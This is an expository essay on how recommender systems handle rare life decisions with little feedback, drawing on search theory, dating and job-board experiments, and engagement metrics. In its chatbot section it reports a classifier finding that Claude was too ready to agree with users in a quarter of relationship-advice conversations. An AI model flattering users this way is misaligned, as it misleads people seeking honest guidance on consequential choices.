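# Recommender objectives for rare, high-stakes decisions with almost no feedback

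## Which decisions these are, and why ordinary feedback fails

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks a few options for a particular person from a pool too large for anyone to look through. Engineers developed the technique largely for shopping sites, films and social media. Dating apps, job boards, school-search sites and property portals now use it too, and their recommendations can influence decisions that shape someone's life for decades.

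The operator is the company or public body that runs the system. The operator's engineers give the system an objective, the quantity it is built to maximize. On most platforms this is some form of engagement, such as clicks, swipes, messages, time spent or return visits. A person choosing a home or a partner cares about welfare, meaning how well her life goes as a result of the decision, after accounting for the time, money and effort she spent searching. (People disagree about whether to use her judgement of her welfare today or in ten years.) When a viewer switches off a dull film, the operator learns of it immediately and can suggest a better one the next day. But a dating app will probably never learn that a couple it introduced had a bad marriage.

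### How a recommender works

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick computation that requires little computing power then narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to a set of candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a score meant to reflect the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the order for secondary aims such as variety. A job board or property site has a much smaller pool but can use the same stages.

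Most of what matters here happens in the ranking. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), the ranking score typically reflects a prediction of how the user will engage with the item. The social network X (2026) has published the code of its "For You" feed, which makes the arithmetic visible. A model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions on seeing a post, among them liking it, replying, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

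score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

In a post's score, likes and shares have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. A more provocative post, with chances of 5%, 5% and 0.2%, scores 0.05 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.35 and ranks higher, although it is twice as likely to be reported. The ranking depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large video platform whose score combines predicted viewing time, likes and shares, with weights based on the platform's business goals.

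The probabilities come from logs of user behavior. Few people fill in ratings, so operators train their models mainly on what *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls implicit feedback, such as purchases, search patterns and the time a user lingers on an item. The system shows the top-scoring items and records the reactions, and engineers train the next version on the enlarged log. This loop corrects many of the model's mistakes. If the model overrates cooking videos for a user, she scrolls past a few of them, and the next version scores them lower.

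The formula can include outcomes other than clicks and likes. For example, an engineer at a job board could add a term for the probability that an applicant will still be glad they took the job three years later. But to predict that probability, the model needs thousands of past cases with the outcome recorded, and an ordinary job board's log has none.

### Four features, and how far each decision has them

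Choosing a partner, a job, a degree or a home differs from choosing a video in four ways. People make these decisions only once or a few times in their lives. The decisions are hard to reverse, since that means a divorce, a resignation, lost years of study or paying legal and moving fees again. The results are slow to show. And people don't find out how the alternatives they rejected would have turned out.

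Marriage is a rare decision for most people. The Census Bureau's *17 Percent Have Said "I Do" More Than Once* (2015) reports how often Americans aged 15 and over had married, using surveys from 2008 to 2012: 52% had married once, 13% twice and 4% three times or more. Younger generations marry later but not more often, according to the bureau's *When and How Often People Marry Changes by Birth Cohort* (2022). Counting marriages undercounts choices of partner, because many couples live together without marrying.

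Jobs are a less clear case. Americans born from 1957 to 1964 held an average of 12.9 jobs from age 18 to 58, but they held 5.6 of those by age 24 and only 2.2 between 45 and 54 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *People born from 1957 to 1964 held an average of 12.9 jobs*, 2025). Those born from 1980 to 1984 show a similar pattern, with an average of 5.6 jobs by age 24 and 9.4 by age 38 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *From age 18 to 38, Americans born 1957–64 held more jobs*, 2026), which works out at one new job every three and a half to four years after the early twenties. The decisions meant here therefore include changing jobs at 45 with a mortgage and children at school, but not taking a summer job as a student.

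Official divorce statistics give a rough measure of how slowly feedback arrives. The Office for National Statistics found that marriages ending in divorce in England and Wales in 2023 had lasted a median of 12.7 years. Many of those couples must have known long before that something was wrong, but no public record would have shown it. For work, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that median tenure with a current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024, which gives a rough idea of how long people live with a choice of employer.

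The table compares the four decisions. Its frequencies for degrees and homes are estimates by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, not official counts.

| Decision | How often people make it | When the result shows | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | By the Census Bureau's count, 52% of Americans aged 15 and over had married once and 17% more than once | Over years; the Office for National Statistics puts the median marriage that ends in divorce at 12.7 years | Swipes, matches and messages, then an account that goes quiet |
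| Job | 12.9 jobs from age 18 to 58 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data, over 40% of them before 25 | Pay and hours within weeks, the effect on a career over years | Searches, clicks and applications; a hire only if someone reports it |
| School or degree | Most students choose a college once, as Thaler and Sunstein observe | Partly during the course, mostly in the working years after it | Pages read, lists saved, applications; sometimes the place a student takes up |
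| Home | At most once or twice a decade for most buyers, on Thaler and Sunstein's estimate | Noise and damp within a year, the neighbourhood and the resale price much later | Saved listings, enquiries and viewings; sometimes a sale |

In every row the operator's view ends at about the point where the person starts to live with the choice.

### Why neither side learns

A video feed gets far more feedback than the decisions in the table. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how short videos reach phones, 100 regular TikTok users donated their viewing histories. They saw 332 videos a day on average, and the median history, covering about six months, held 46,600 different videos. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports the same daily average and notes that such files record the date and time of every view, with separate lists of likes and shares. The donors were regular users who volunteered,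 so a typical user may well watch less. Even so, the average donor gave the operator about 25 times as many reactions in a day as the average member of the older American generation had jobs in four decades.

People choose a job or a home too few times to improve by practice. Some lessons carry over. For example, someone who has worked for a bad manager may ask sharper questions at the next interview. But by the next decision, people are older, want different things and face a different market, and they have learned little about options they have never tried. They have also had hardly any practice at setting a reservation value (the lowest value at which accepting an option beats further search), which they need to decide when to stop looking.

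The operator, by contrast, sees many of these decisions but not how they turn out. A large job board may contribute to thousands of hires a week, so it could learn from many users even though each one rarely changes jobs, but its logs don't include the outcomes. Similarly, when someone deletes a dating app, the operator records the same event whether they found a partner or gave up. It could ask users what happened, and some would answer, but the most important answers would come years later, after the ranking model that made the introduction had been replaced and the people on the app had changed.

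Waiting longer for outcomes would not solve the whole problem either. If Y(a) is how well a person's life goes when she takes option a, and Y(b) is how well it goes when she takes option b, then steering her towards a is worth Y(a) − Y(b) to her. An operator that followed her for twenty years after she took a would learn Y(a) but never Y(b). The same is true of a single video choice, but a feed can show the same viewer the other kind of video the next day, in much the same mood, and compare her reactions. A student who chose one degree at 18 cannot return to that age and choose the other. Meanwhile, engineers keep retraining the model on the reactions in the log.

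### When people choose badly without help

Thaler and Sunstein, in their 2008 work on nudges, wrote that people most need help with choices that are difficult or rare, have delayed effects, offer poor feedback, or involve options whose experience is hard to predict. They compare poor feedback to practising golf putts without seeing where the balls end up, which a player could do all day without improving. They also note that people usually get feedback only on the options they take, so someone who always drives the long way home may never discover the short one.

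Some economists had objected that laboratory evidence of bad choices came from trivial stakes and inexperienced subjects, and that people would get important things right with practice. Thaler and Sunstein replied that higher stakes seem to make little difference to performance, and that people make life's big decisions without practice. The second reply is the stronger one here, and the job and marriage figures above fit it. But their account rests mostly on examples and everyday observation, and it does not measure how many people end up with the wrong spouse or the wrong degree. They were unsure whether a few practice marriages would lower the divorce rate, and they did not want governments telling people whom to marry.

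One proposed remedy is help from someone who arranges the choice well. For example, tourists can ask a waiter what foreigners tend to like, and he can answer because he has served hundreds of them and seen what they left on the plate. The operator of a property site that never hears from buyers after the sale has served just as many people and knows a lot about what they click on. But it may know little more than a buyer does about the question she would most want to ask, which is whether earlier buyers were happy with their homes.

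### Why reputation is a weak check

An older remedy for bad products is that sellers who disappoint people lose customers. Two economics papers help explain when this works. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated the qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying from those that show only in use. Economists now speak of search goods and experience goods. A chair is mostly the first, and a restaurant meal is mostly the second. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. One of their examples was removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so she cannot tell whether she needed the operation.

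A home has search, experience and credence qualities. The buyer can measure the floor before she signs, and she hears the neighbours once she has moved in, but she will never know whether the house in the next street would have suited her better. The quality of a recommendation is also largely a credence quality, because a user who sees ten flats out of four thousand cannot check whether the ten were well chosen.

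Reputation works well for restaurants because diners can judge a meal the same evening, decide whether to return, and tell their friends while the same cook still works there. With a degree or a marriage, people learn much later whether they chose well, and they seldom choose again. Other people's reviews help somewhat, especially with faults that would bother anyone, such as a damp building or an employer who pays late. They help much less when quality depends on the fit between two particular people, or between a student and a course. Reputation therefore protects people only weakly in these decisions. Thaler and Sunstein reach a similar view of insurance, which buyers also struggle to judge from experience. They argue that competition often protects people, but that a company can sometimes earn more by catering to customers' mistakes than by correcting them.

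### Chatbots as recommenders

People now also put these decisions to chatbots. Someone who asks which of two job offers to take, or which towns to consider, gets back one answer or a short list out of many possible ones, so the chatbot acts as a recommender, though without a catalogue or a visible score. *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts's survey of the British public, found that 31% of regular users turned to such systems for personal and emotional support, which is a broader category than decisions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring decisions. It began with a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026, and reduced these to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 6% of those, the user asked what to do in their own life. Of these requests, 26% concerned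 work and careers and 12% relationships.

The chatbot receives only the user's account. An automated classifier flagged it as too ready to agree with the user in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show how people acted afterwards or whom they would have asked instead, much as a dating app cannot tell what happened to a user who has gone quiet.

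*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that did follow up with people who had received advice. The trial randomly assigned 2,302 people either to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, or to a chat about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did almost 60% of the hobby group, which suggests that people readily report following advice. More than 60% reported following even the advice that a classifier had rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. The trial found no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby group. For a career move, that result is weak evidence of either benefit or harm,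 because three weeks after the conversation someone who had taken advice to resign might still have been working out her notice.

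## Working out how long a person should search and when to stop

Someone who has just viewed a decent flat has to decide whether to take it or keep looking. Another viewing would take an afternoon, but the next flat might be better. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1960s, and the simplest models have exact solutions. A designer can use these models to work out how much a person gains from searching and how much a recommender could add.

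### The reservation value

In George Stigler's 1961 model, a buyer decides in advance how many sellers to ask for a price, then buys from the cheapest. Each extra quote tends to lower the best price by less than the one before, so the buyer should add sellers only while the expected saving exceeds the cost of asking. In McCall's *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970), a job seeker instead decides after each offer whether to keep searching. He pays a cost c for each offer and knows the distribution the offers come from.

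Suppose she can have an option worth z. If she looks once more and finds one worth x, she gains x − z when x is better and nothing when it is worse. The reservation value is the z at which the expected gain from one more look equals its cost:

E[max(x − z, 0)] = c

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the next option beats z with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it beats z by (100 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, (100 − z)²/200. If each look subtracts 2 points, setting the expected gain equal to 2 gives (100 − z)² = 400, so z = 80. One option in five is at least that good, so the search takes five looks on average. If each look subtracts only 0.5 points, z rises to 90 and the search takes ten looks on average.

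The net value of the whole search always equals z, because z is defined as the value at which taking an option and continuing to search are equally good. At a cost of 2 per look, she accepts an option worth 90 on average (halfway between 80 and 100), and subtracting 10 for her five looks leaves 80. At a cost of 0.5, the accepted option is worth 95 on average, and subtracting 5 for the search leaves 90.

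This makes z more useful to a designer than the number of looks. In the example, lowering the cost of a viewing doubled the number of looks and left the searcher 10 points better off, but people also look more when an operator pads the pool with poor options. Searching isn't worth the cost if z is lower than the value of staying put, which is how McCall used the model to explain why some unemployed people stop looking for work. Similarly, someone whose current home is worth 85 to her should ignore the market when a viewing costs 2 points and start looking when it costs 0.5.

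Being able to stop at any point improves the average result considerably. If 2 points are deducted for each option viewed, the best plan under Stigler's rule is to view six options and take the best, which yields 85.7 − 12 = 73.7 on average. A searcher who decides as she goes averages 80. The exact value of her standard, z, matters less, since setting it at 75 or 85 instead of 80 lowers her average by less than one point.

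In this model, she should stay just as choosy as the search goes on. After twenty disappointing flats, the pool and the cost of a viewing haven't changed, so she should still hold out for 80.

### Searchers who misjudge the market

McCall also asked what happens when a job seeker is wrong about the offers she can expect. Take the numbers above, with each look subtracting 2 points from her result, and suppose she thinks every offer is worth 10 points more than it is. She sets her reservation value at 90 and expects to need five looks, but on average she needs ten. The offer she accepts is worth 95 on average, and subtracting 20 for the looks leaves her with 75, instead of the 80 she would get with correct beliefs. If she overestimates by 20 points, she holds out for 100 and never finds it. Underestimating does less harm, leaving her with 78.3 if she is off by 10 points and 75 if she is off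 by 20.

Job seekers do seem to make the more costly mistake of setting their reservation value too high. Johannes Spinnewijn found that unemployed Americans greatly overestimated how quickly they would find work. Andreas Mueller, Spinnewijn and Giorgio Topa later found the same bias, especially among the long-term unemployed, although people's expectations did help predict who would find a job. These surveys asked how long it would take to find work, not how good the offers would be. But someone who expects offers to arrive faster than they do will underestimate how long she must wait for a better one, and so will set her reservation value too high.

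Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa found that people did not lower their expectations as their unemployment went on, though experience should correct excessive optimism. In the model in the last part of McCall's paper, a searcher revises her beliefs after every offer, which shortens her search if she started out too optimistic. An operator could help by telling job seekers how long people with similar qualifications took to find work and what they were paid. It could also make them more over-optimistic, for instance by filling the first page with exceptional jobs that few applicants get.

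### Which option to look at first

McCall's job seeker cannot tell one offer from another until she sees it, but people using a property site know something about each listing before they visit. One listing may be a standard flat in a familiar block, and another an old house that could be wonderful or hopeless. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the search problem for options that differ in risk and in the cost of inspecting them. He pictured each option as a closed box with an unknown prize inside and a fee for opening it, and called this Pandora's problem.

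Each box has its own reservation value, which comes from the same equation as before but with that box's cost and range of prizes. The searcher opens the boxes in order from highest reservation value to lowest. She stops when the best prize she has found is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

Suppose each viewing subtracts 1 point from her result. The standard flat is certain to be worth 50, so its reservation value z satisfies 50 − z = 1, which gives z = 49. The old house is worth 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so 0.3 × (100 − z) = 1 and z is about 96.7. She should view the house first because its reservation value is higher, even though it is worth only 30 on average.

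If she starts with the flat, she will view the house anyway, because a 30% chance of gaining another 50 points easily outweighs the 1 point lost by viewing it. She then averages 63 points. If she starts with the house, she has a 30% chance of finding what she wants and skipping the second viewing, which raises the average to 63.3. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains an example of Weitzman's in the same way. The searcher would open the other box whatever she found in the seemingly better one, so starting with the seemingly better one does not help her decide what to do next.

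Bad outcomes barely matter, since the applicant can walk away from them. Weitzman showed that changing a box's prizes below its reservation value doesn't change that value. A list sorted by average rating ignores this and puts an employer that everyone rates as decent above one that some people love and others can't stand, even when the applicant could quickly learn from an interview which group she belongs to.

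This doesn't justify simply putting risky options first. In the example, the better order gains only 0.3 points. Whether the house appears matters far more, because a searcher who sees only the flat ends up with 49. If she will view just one property, the average is the better guide, since the flat alone yields 49 and the house alone 29. Weitzman warned that his rule does not work when the searcher can open only some of the boxes, so the right order for someone who will view ten homes may be wrong for someone who will view one.

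Weitzman's rule also assumes that inspection reveals what an option is worth. If she learned nothing from a viewing about whether the house would turn out wonderful or hopeless, the house would be worth 30 to her both before and after, and its reservation value would fall from 96.7 to 29. Real viewings reveal some of what matters, such as the light and the layout, but not the neighbours. To use the rule, an operator has to estimate how much of the variation people can discover before they commit, and it can't work that out from the spread of ratings alone.

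Jobs are easier to leave than houses, which changes the calculation again. Brian McCall, in *Job Search, Matching Information, and the Behavior of Reservation Wages*, modelled jobs whose value a worker can only partly judge before starting. In this model, other things being equal, job seekers should try the more uncertain jobs earlier and accept a lower wage for them. This makes sense if a worker can easily leave a job that doesn't suit her, but it is a poor guide to choices that are harder to reverse, such as marriage.

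People also sometimes accept an option without inspecting it, as students do when they take a place at a university they have never visited. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) showed that this possibility can change both the order of inspection and when to stop. In the example above, viewing the standard flat wastes 1 point because its value is already certain. If the house disappoints her, she can take the flat unseen, which raises the average result from 63.3 to 64.

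### When rejected options are gone

Weitzman's searcher can always go back to a box she has opened, but a good flat may go to someone else within hours. Mathematicians study an extreme version of this difficulty called the secretary problem. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) sets out the standard form, in which an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order. She can compare each applicant only with those she has already met, cannot return to anyone she has passed over, and counts any result except hiring the best applicant as a failure.

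The employer's best strategy is to reject the first few applicants and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. Suppose there are n applicants and she rejects a share x of them at the start. The best applicant is equally likely to be in any position. If that position is j, after the rejected group, she hires this person only if the best of the previous j − 1 applicants was in the rejected group, which has probability xn/(j − 1). Averaging over all positions, her chance of hiring the best applicant is approximately −x ln x for large n. This is highest when x = 1/e, or about 37%, and the maximum is also about 37%. With ten applicants, she should reject the first three, which gives her about a 40% chance of hiring the best one.

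She uses the first 37% of applicants only to learn how good applicants tend to be. If she already knows the distribution of quality, she can skip this stage and accept any applicant who is the best so far and meets a standard that falls as fewer remain. With seven applicants, she should hire the first only if that person is above roughly the 88th percentile, but she should hire the sixth if that person is above the median and better than everyone before. Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, gives this strategy a success rate of about 58% when there are very many options.

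A recommender could supply this knowledge. Someone renting in a city for the first time has to view several flats to learn what her money buys, and may lose a good one meanwhile. A property site already has thousands of listings and could show her at the first viewing that the flat is better than 88% of those let at that price in the past year.

Partial knowledge helps less. Samuels reports that a searcher who knows that values are spread evenly over a range, and knows the range's width but not its position, can guarantee a success rate of about 44%. If she knows neither the width nor the position, no strategy guarantees her more than the original 37%. So telling a renter that flats vary a lot would not help her much, because she needs to know how good the good ones are.

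The gap between 37% and 58% is only a rough guide to how much information helps, because hardly anyone regards the second-best flat in a city as a failure. Samuels also covers a searcher who wants the best possible rank on average. Even with very many options, she can expect to get about the fourth best if she knows nothing about the market, and something close to the second best if she knows the distribution. By this measure, the uninformed searcher already does well. In practice, the operator knows the distribution of rents and floor areas but not of how happy this particular person would be in each flat, which also limits how much its information can help.

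Information that helps one searcher may also send everyone to the same place. *Efficient Segmentation of Search Markets* (Mekonnen, 2025) models a market in which public information about seller quality directs buyers towards some sellers and away from others. The best way to divide such a market depends partly on how buyers affect one another's chances, which the single-searcher models leave out.

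### Do people stop too early?

Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport tested people on versions of the secretary problem in 1997 and 2000 and found they tended to stop too soon. That may not be a mistake, because each extra look takes time, which the secretary problem ignores. But people also searched too little in experiments that charged them for every look. Kogut found in 1990 that his subjects stopped early even after he allowed for risk aversion, and Sonnemans reached a similar conclusion in 1998.

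*Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019), a much larger experiment, found that people stopped both too early and too late. In total, 6,537 people played an online game 48,336 times. Each game had 7 or 15 boxes containing different sums of money, and a player won only by stopping at the largest. Players knew nothing about the likely amounts at first, but the amounts each player saw came from the same distribution in every game. In their first game, players stopped at about a quarter of the amounts that an ideal player would have passed over, and they also passed over many that they should have accepted. They searched slightly less over the next few games, which suggests that stopping too late was the first mistake they corrected.

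Counting how often people stop before reaching the best option can be a misleading way to judge whether they stop too soon. Goldstein and colleagues simulated a player with perfect memory and no lapses, and it too lost more often by stopping before the largest amount than after it. If users accept a job and the operator later finds a better one in its listings, the operator cannot conclude that they were hasty.

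In their first games, players won less often than they would have with the classic 37% strategy. They matched it by about the second game and eventually came within 5 to 10 percentage points of the best possible win rate. With 7 boxes, that rate is 62%, compared with 41% for someone who doesn't know the distribution. The players were volunteers, recruited partly through a popular blog, and had no money at stake.

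They also had help that people making life decisions don't get. After each game, the website showed them what was in every box, including the unopened ones, and then let them start again with boxes of the same kind. In earlier experiments, subjects who were told the distribution at the outset showed no improvement with practice. No players in the new experiment were given that information, so the results can't show how much better a beginner would do with it. The discouraging first games are probably the closest comparison to buying a first home.

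### Making search cheaper on a dating platform

The best field evidence on search costs here comes from dating. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment that a dating platform ran in 2016 with 100,000 new users. Normally, users who didn't pay for a premium account could find out whether someone had liked them only by liking that person first. For 30 days, a random half of the new users could see who had liked them without having to do this. The researchers treat the fear of an unreturned like as a search cost, which the change removed whenever the other person had already liked the user.

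The analysis covers 15,805 heterosexual users of the mobile app. A match means that the user started a conversation and the two people exchanged at least four messages. Matches with people who had already liked the user rose by 12% for men and 28% for women. The absolute change was small, from 0.25 to 0.28 matches per man over the month and from 0.32 to 0.41 per woman. Matches with everyone else did not change significantly, though men sent these people about 15% fewer likes.

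The number of sessions was about the same in both groups, so unlike the searcher in McCall's model, these users did not search noticeably more when searching became easier. But they wrote more often to people they would otherwise have thought out of reach, and the couples who matched differed more in age, education and race. The average age gap was 4.5 years instead of 4.1.

Yoo and colleagues then used a model of the users' preferences to simulate who would pair up with whom. The information moved people's partners up their own rankings by at most 2.3 percentage points, depending on their sex and on which side proposed. With the effort and anxiety of liking and messaging subtracted, the gain was 54% for men and 77% for women when their own side proposed, but under 1% when the other side did. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from saved effort and anxiety rather than from better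 partners. The simulation gave the information to only one side, so it doesn't show what would happen if everyone had it. The experiment tracked users for three months and did not record whether they met or were happy together.

### Where life decisions depart from the models

Ferguson retells the astronomer Johannes Kepler's search for a second wife, which broke nearly every assumption of the secretary problem. Between 1611 and 1613 Kepler considered eleven women. He was strongly drawn to the fifth, but his friends thought her too poor and persuaded him to propose to the fourth. She turned him down because he had waited too long. He then met the remaining candidates and eventually married the fifth, apparently happily.

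Refusals like the one Kepler received lower the value of searching. If an option accepts the searcher with probability q, the condition becomes q × E[max(x − z, 0)] = c. With a cost of 2 and values from 0 to 100, being refused half the time lowers the reservation value from 80 to about 72 and raises the average number of options examined from five to seven. In practice, the most attractive employers and partners refuse more often, which lowers the reservation value further. Models of job search with applications account for this by giving each job its own chance of success.

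People also learn what they want while they search. A first-time buyer may discover at the third viewing that she can't bear traffic noise, and then have to revise her opinion of the first two homes. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, proved that simple reservation values remain optimal for many ways of learning about the options. Learning about one's own tastes is harder to handle this way, because a single viewing can change the value of every home on the list. An early viewing can therefore be useful even if the buyer would never live in that home. Weitzman thought it plausible that searchers should start with the options that reveal the most about the others, but saw no simple rule for doing so.

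A searcher with a deadline should lower her standard as it approaches. Ferguson describes a 1956 version of the problem by the mathematician Leo Moser, in which looks are free but limited in number. With values from 0 to 100, a searcher with one look left can expect 50 from it, so she should accept anything better than that now. With two looks left her standard is 62.5, and with ten it is about 86. Someone who hopes to have children, or whose savings are running out, faces a similar limit. An operator that calculated her reservation value once and kept using it would encourage her to hold out too long.

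Age matters even without a deadline, because it affects how long people can enjoy a better choice. McCall's more general model takes account of how long a job will last. Suppose a job is worth between 0 and 100 points a year and each look takes away 20 points. Leaving aside interest and the time lost in searching, someone with forty working years ahead should hold out for 90 points a year, and someone with ten should accept 80. A 27-year-old may therefore need to turn down a job that a 57-year-old with the same tastes should take.

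## Checking what clicks, time spent and return visits reward

The search model gives the net value of a search as well as its length, so we can use it to test the signals operators train their recommenders on. A good signal rises when a change to the site makes the searcher better off and falls when a change makes her worse off.

### Time spent

The flat hunter in the earlier example faces values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and loses 2 points with each viewing. She accepts the first flat worth at least 80, which takes five viewings on average. If the operator fills half of her list with flats that are worthless to her, and she knows the proportion but can't identify those flats in advance, only half of her viewings can lead to a gain, just as when half of the options refuse her. She then accepts about one flat in seven. Her average search lengthens from 5 viewings to about 7.1, and its net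 value falls from 80 to about 71.7. A system trained to maximize time spent would therefore learn to add worthless flats to her list.

Her search can also get longer for good reasons. The table includes one search where each viewing deducts only 1 point, and another in a better market, where flats are worth up to 200.

| Search | Average viewings | Average value of the flat she takes | Total cost of viewings | Net value |
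|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Half the list is worthless | 7.1 | 85.9 | 14.1 | 71.7 |
| Viewings cost half as much | 7.1 | 92.9 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| Flats are worth up to 200 | 7.1 | 185.9 | 14.1 | 171.7 |

The last three searches are equally long on average. In each, she has the same 14% chance of stopping at any given viewing, so the operator would also see the same mix of short and long searches. The operator therefore can't tell from the number of viewings whether she gained or lost.

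Counting minutes instead of viewings doesn't help. If every viewing takes the same time, padding the list and doubling the value of the flats each add 41% to the total. If the operator instead halves the time each viewing takes, the user spends less time overall, and a system trained on time spent would treat the improvement as a loss.

### Clicks, swipes, applications and matches

A click shows that a listing looked worth opening. A system trained on clicks would learn which photographs and prices attract people, and it would count a flat that drew many clicks as a success, even if it disappointed every visitor. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) report that current job recommenders typically aim at clicks, applications or hires. They worked with the French public employment service, which already had one system that reflected job seekers' stated preferences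 and another that used machine learning to predict hires.

An application takes more effort than a click, so it is better evidence of interest. But people apply both for jobs that are barely worth the trouble and for jobs that would change their lives, and the log records each as one application. A system trained on hires would instead learn to suggest jobs that the applicant can easily get, including some she would want to leave within a month. Bied and colleagues propose ranking vacancies by expected surplus, which accounts for both the gain from a job and the chance of getting it.

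In their setting, a ranking based on predicted applications did almost as well for job seekers as one designed to approximate the best ranking for their welfare. However, welfare was estimated from people's decisions to apply, so the comparison doesn't show how happy they were in the job afterwards.

Matching platforms often predict whether both sides will respond. On Wantedly Visit, a job platform run by a Tokyo company, recruiters see a list of candidates and can send them messages called scouts. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, describe its earlier recommender, which ranked candidates by this product:

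P(match) = P(scout) × P(reply)

A candidate with a 20% chance of receiving a scout message and a 50% chance of replying to it would score 10%. The ranking favored candidates who were already likely to match and left many others with few messages. The score covers only the message and the reply, so it doesn't reflect whether an interview or a job follows.

Dating companies publish less about their training targets. *Why we've fallen out of love with dating apps* (2025), by Luong of Warwick Business School, describes how the apps let users set filters such as age, but then infer "revealed preferences" from swipes and messages. Someone who says she would date people of many ages may still see mostly one age group because she has tended to swipe right on it. Luong writes only that the inferred preferences "seem to" have a large influence. Her research concerned bored and frustrated users, so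 the article is better evidence of what users suspect than of how the apps work.

The swipes could show what people want more accurately than the settings, since people don't always know or admit what attracts them. But a swipe takes a second and depends heavily on a photograph. Finding out which was the better guide would require data on how the relationships went.

### The inversion problem

These signals share a weakness that *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) traces to a confusion about what an algorithm is for. The algorithm predicts behavior, but its designers usually want to know something about the user's mind, such as what she prefers. They have to infer this from her behavior, much as a submarine's crew infers an object's distance from the time a sound takes to return. The crew can rely on physicists' knowledge of how fast sound travels at a given temperature, pressure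 and salinity, but designers rarely have an equally precise account of how preferences turn into clicks.

Kleinberg et al. illustrate the problem with an imaginary "smart" pantry that restocks itself with whatever its owner eats. The owner buys only small bags of Doritos because he knows he will finish any bag he finds. The pantry orders larger bags, he eats those too, and the next order is larger still. With more data, the pantry would predict his eating more accurately, but it still wouldn't help him eat the way he wants to.

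An audit of Facebook found a similar gap between behavior and preference. For Black and white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of their own race, although users said in a survey that they valued both equally. The audit did not find this pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on more deliberate choices. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. If speed is the cause, a dating app that learns from rapid swipes is more prone to this bias than a job board that learns from applications.

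Lapses of self-control are a concern even when the decision is a marriage or a mortgage, which people think about for months, because most of the operator's data come from quick actions along the way. People also get the final decision wrong, and *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) takes it as a fact that they make mistakes even on very consequential decisions. Removing every lapse of self-control would still not make time spent a safe objective, because the padded list misleads an operator even when the searcher is perfectly rational.

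Kleinberg et al. suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking on an article, with slower ones, such as reading it to the end. Where the two differ, the quick action is probably weaker evidence of what the user wants. They also suggest surveying a small sample of users about what they value and applying the results to similar users and items. They don't expect either method to recover preferences perfectly, but they point out that partial corrections have worked before. Search engines improved once engineers allowed for people's habit of clicking on results near the top of the page, even when better ones were further down.

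A property site could use both ideas during a search, for example by weighting a second viewing more than a click and asking some users whether a viewing was worth the trip. That would correct for misleading photographs, but it would not show what the buyer thinks of the home three years later.

### A user who scrolls for longer than she wants to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turn the snacking problem into a mathematical model of a feed. They treat the user as an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and measure her welfare by the forward-looking self's preferences. Each item is worth v on average to the forward-looking self while her interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth W to her elsewhere. After each item, her interest continues with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability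 p, whether or not the forward-looking self has had enough.

A visit therefore has two phases. The user first sees 1/(1 − q) items on average that she wants to see, and gains v − W from each. She then sees p/(1 − p) more because she can't stop, and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. With no impulsive scrolling, she sees ten items and gains 5. If the operator makes the feed harder to put down, so that p rises to 0.8, she sees fourteen items and her gain falls to 1. If the operator instead makes the feed more interesting, so that she wants to see fourteen items, her visit is just as long but her gain rises to 7.

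If p keeps rising, visits grow longer until p reaches about 0.83. At that point the five unwanted items cancel the whole gain, and any further increase makes her stop visiting. The operator would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when an operator can change only p, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

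Content that is hard to put down may also be better in this model. If v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's net value increases from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls. But session length keeps rising after the peak. The operator in the model wants its users to be happy, but fails because it takes long visits as a sign of happiness.

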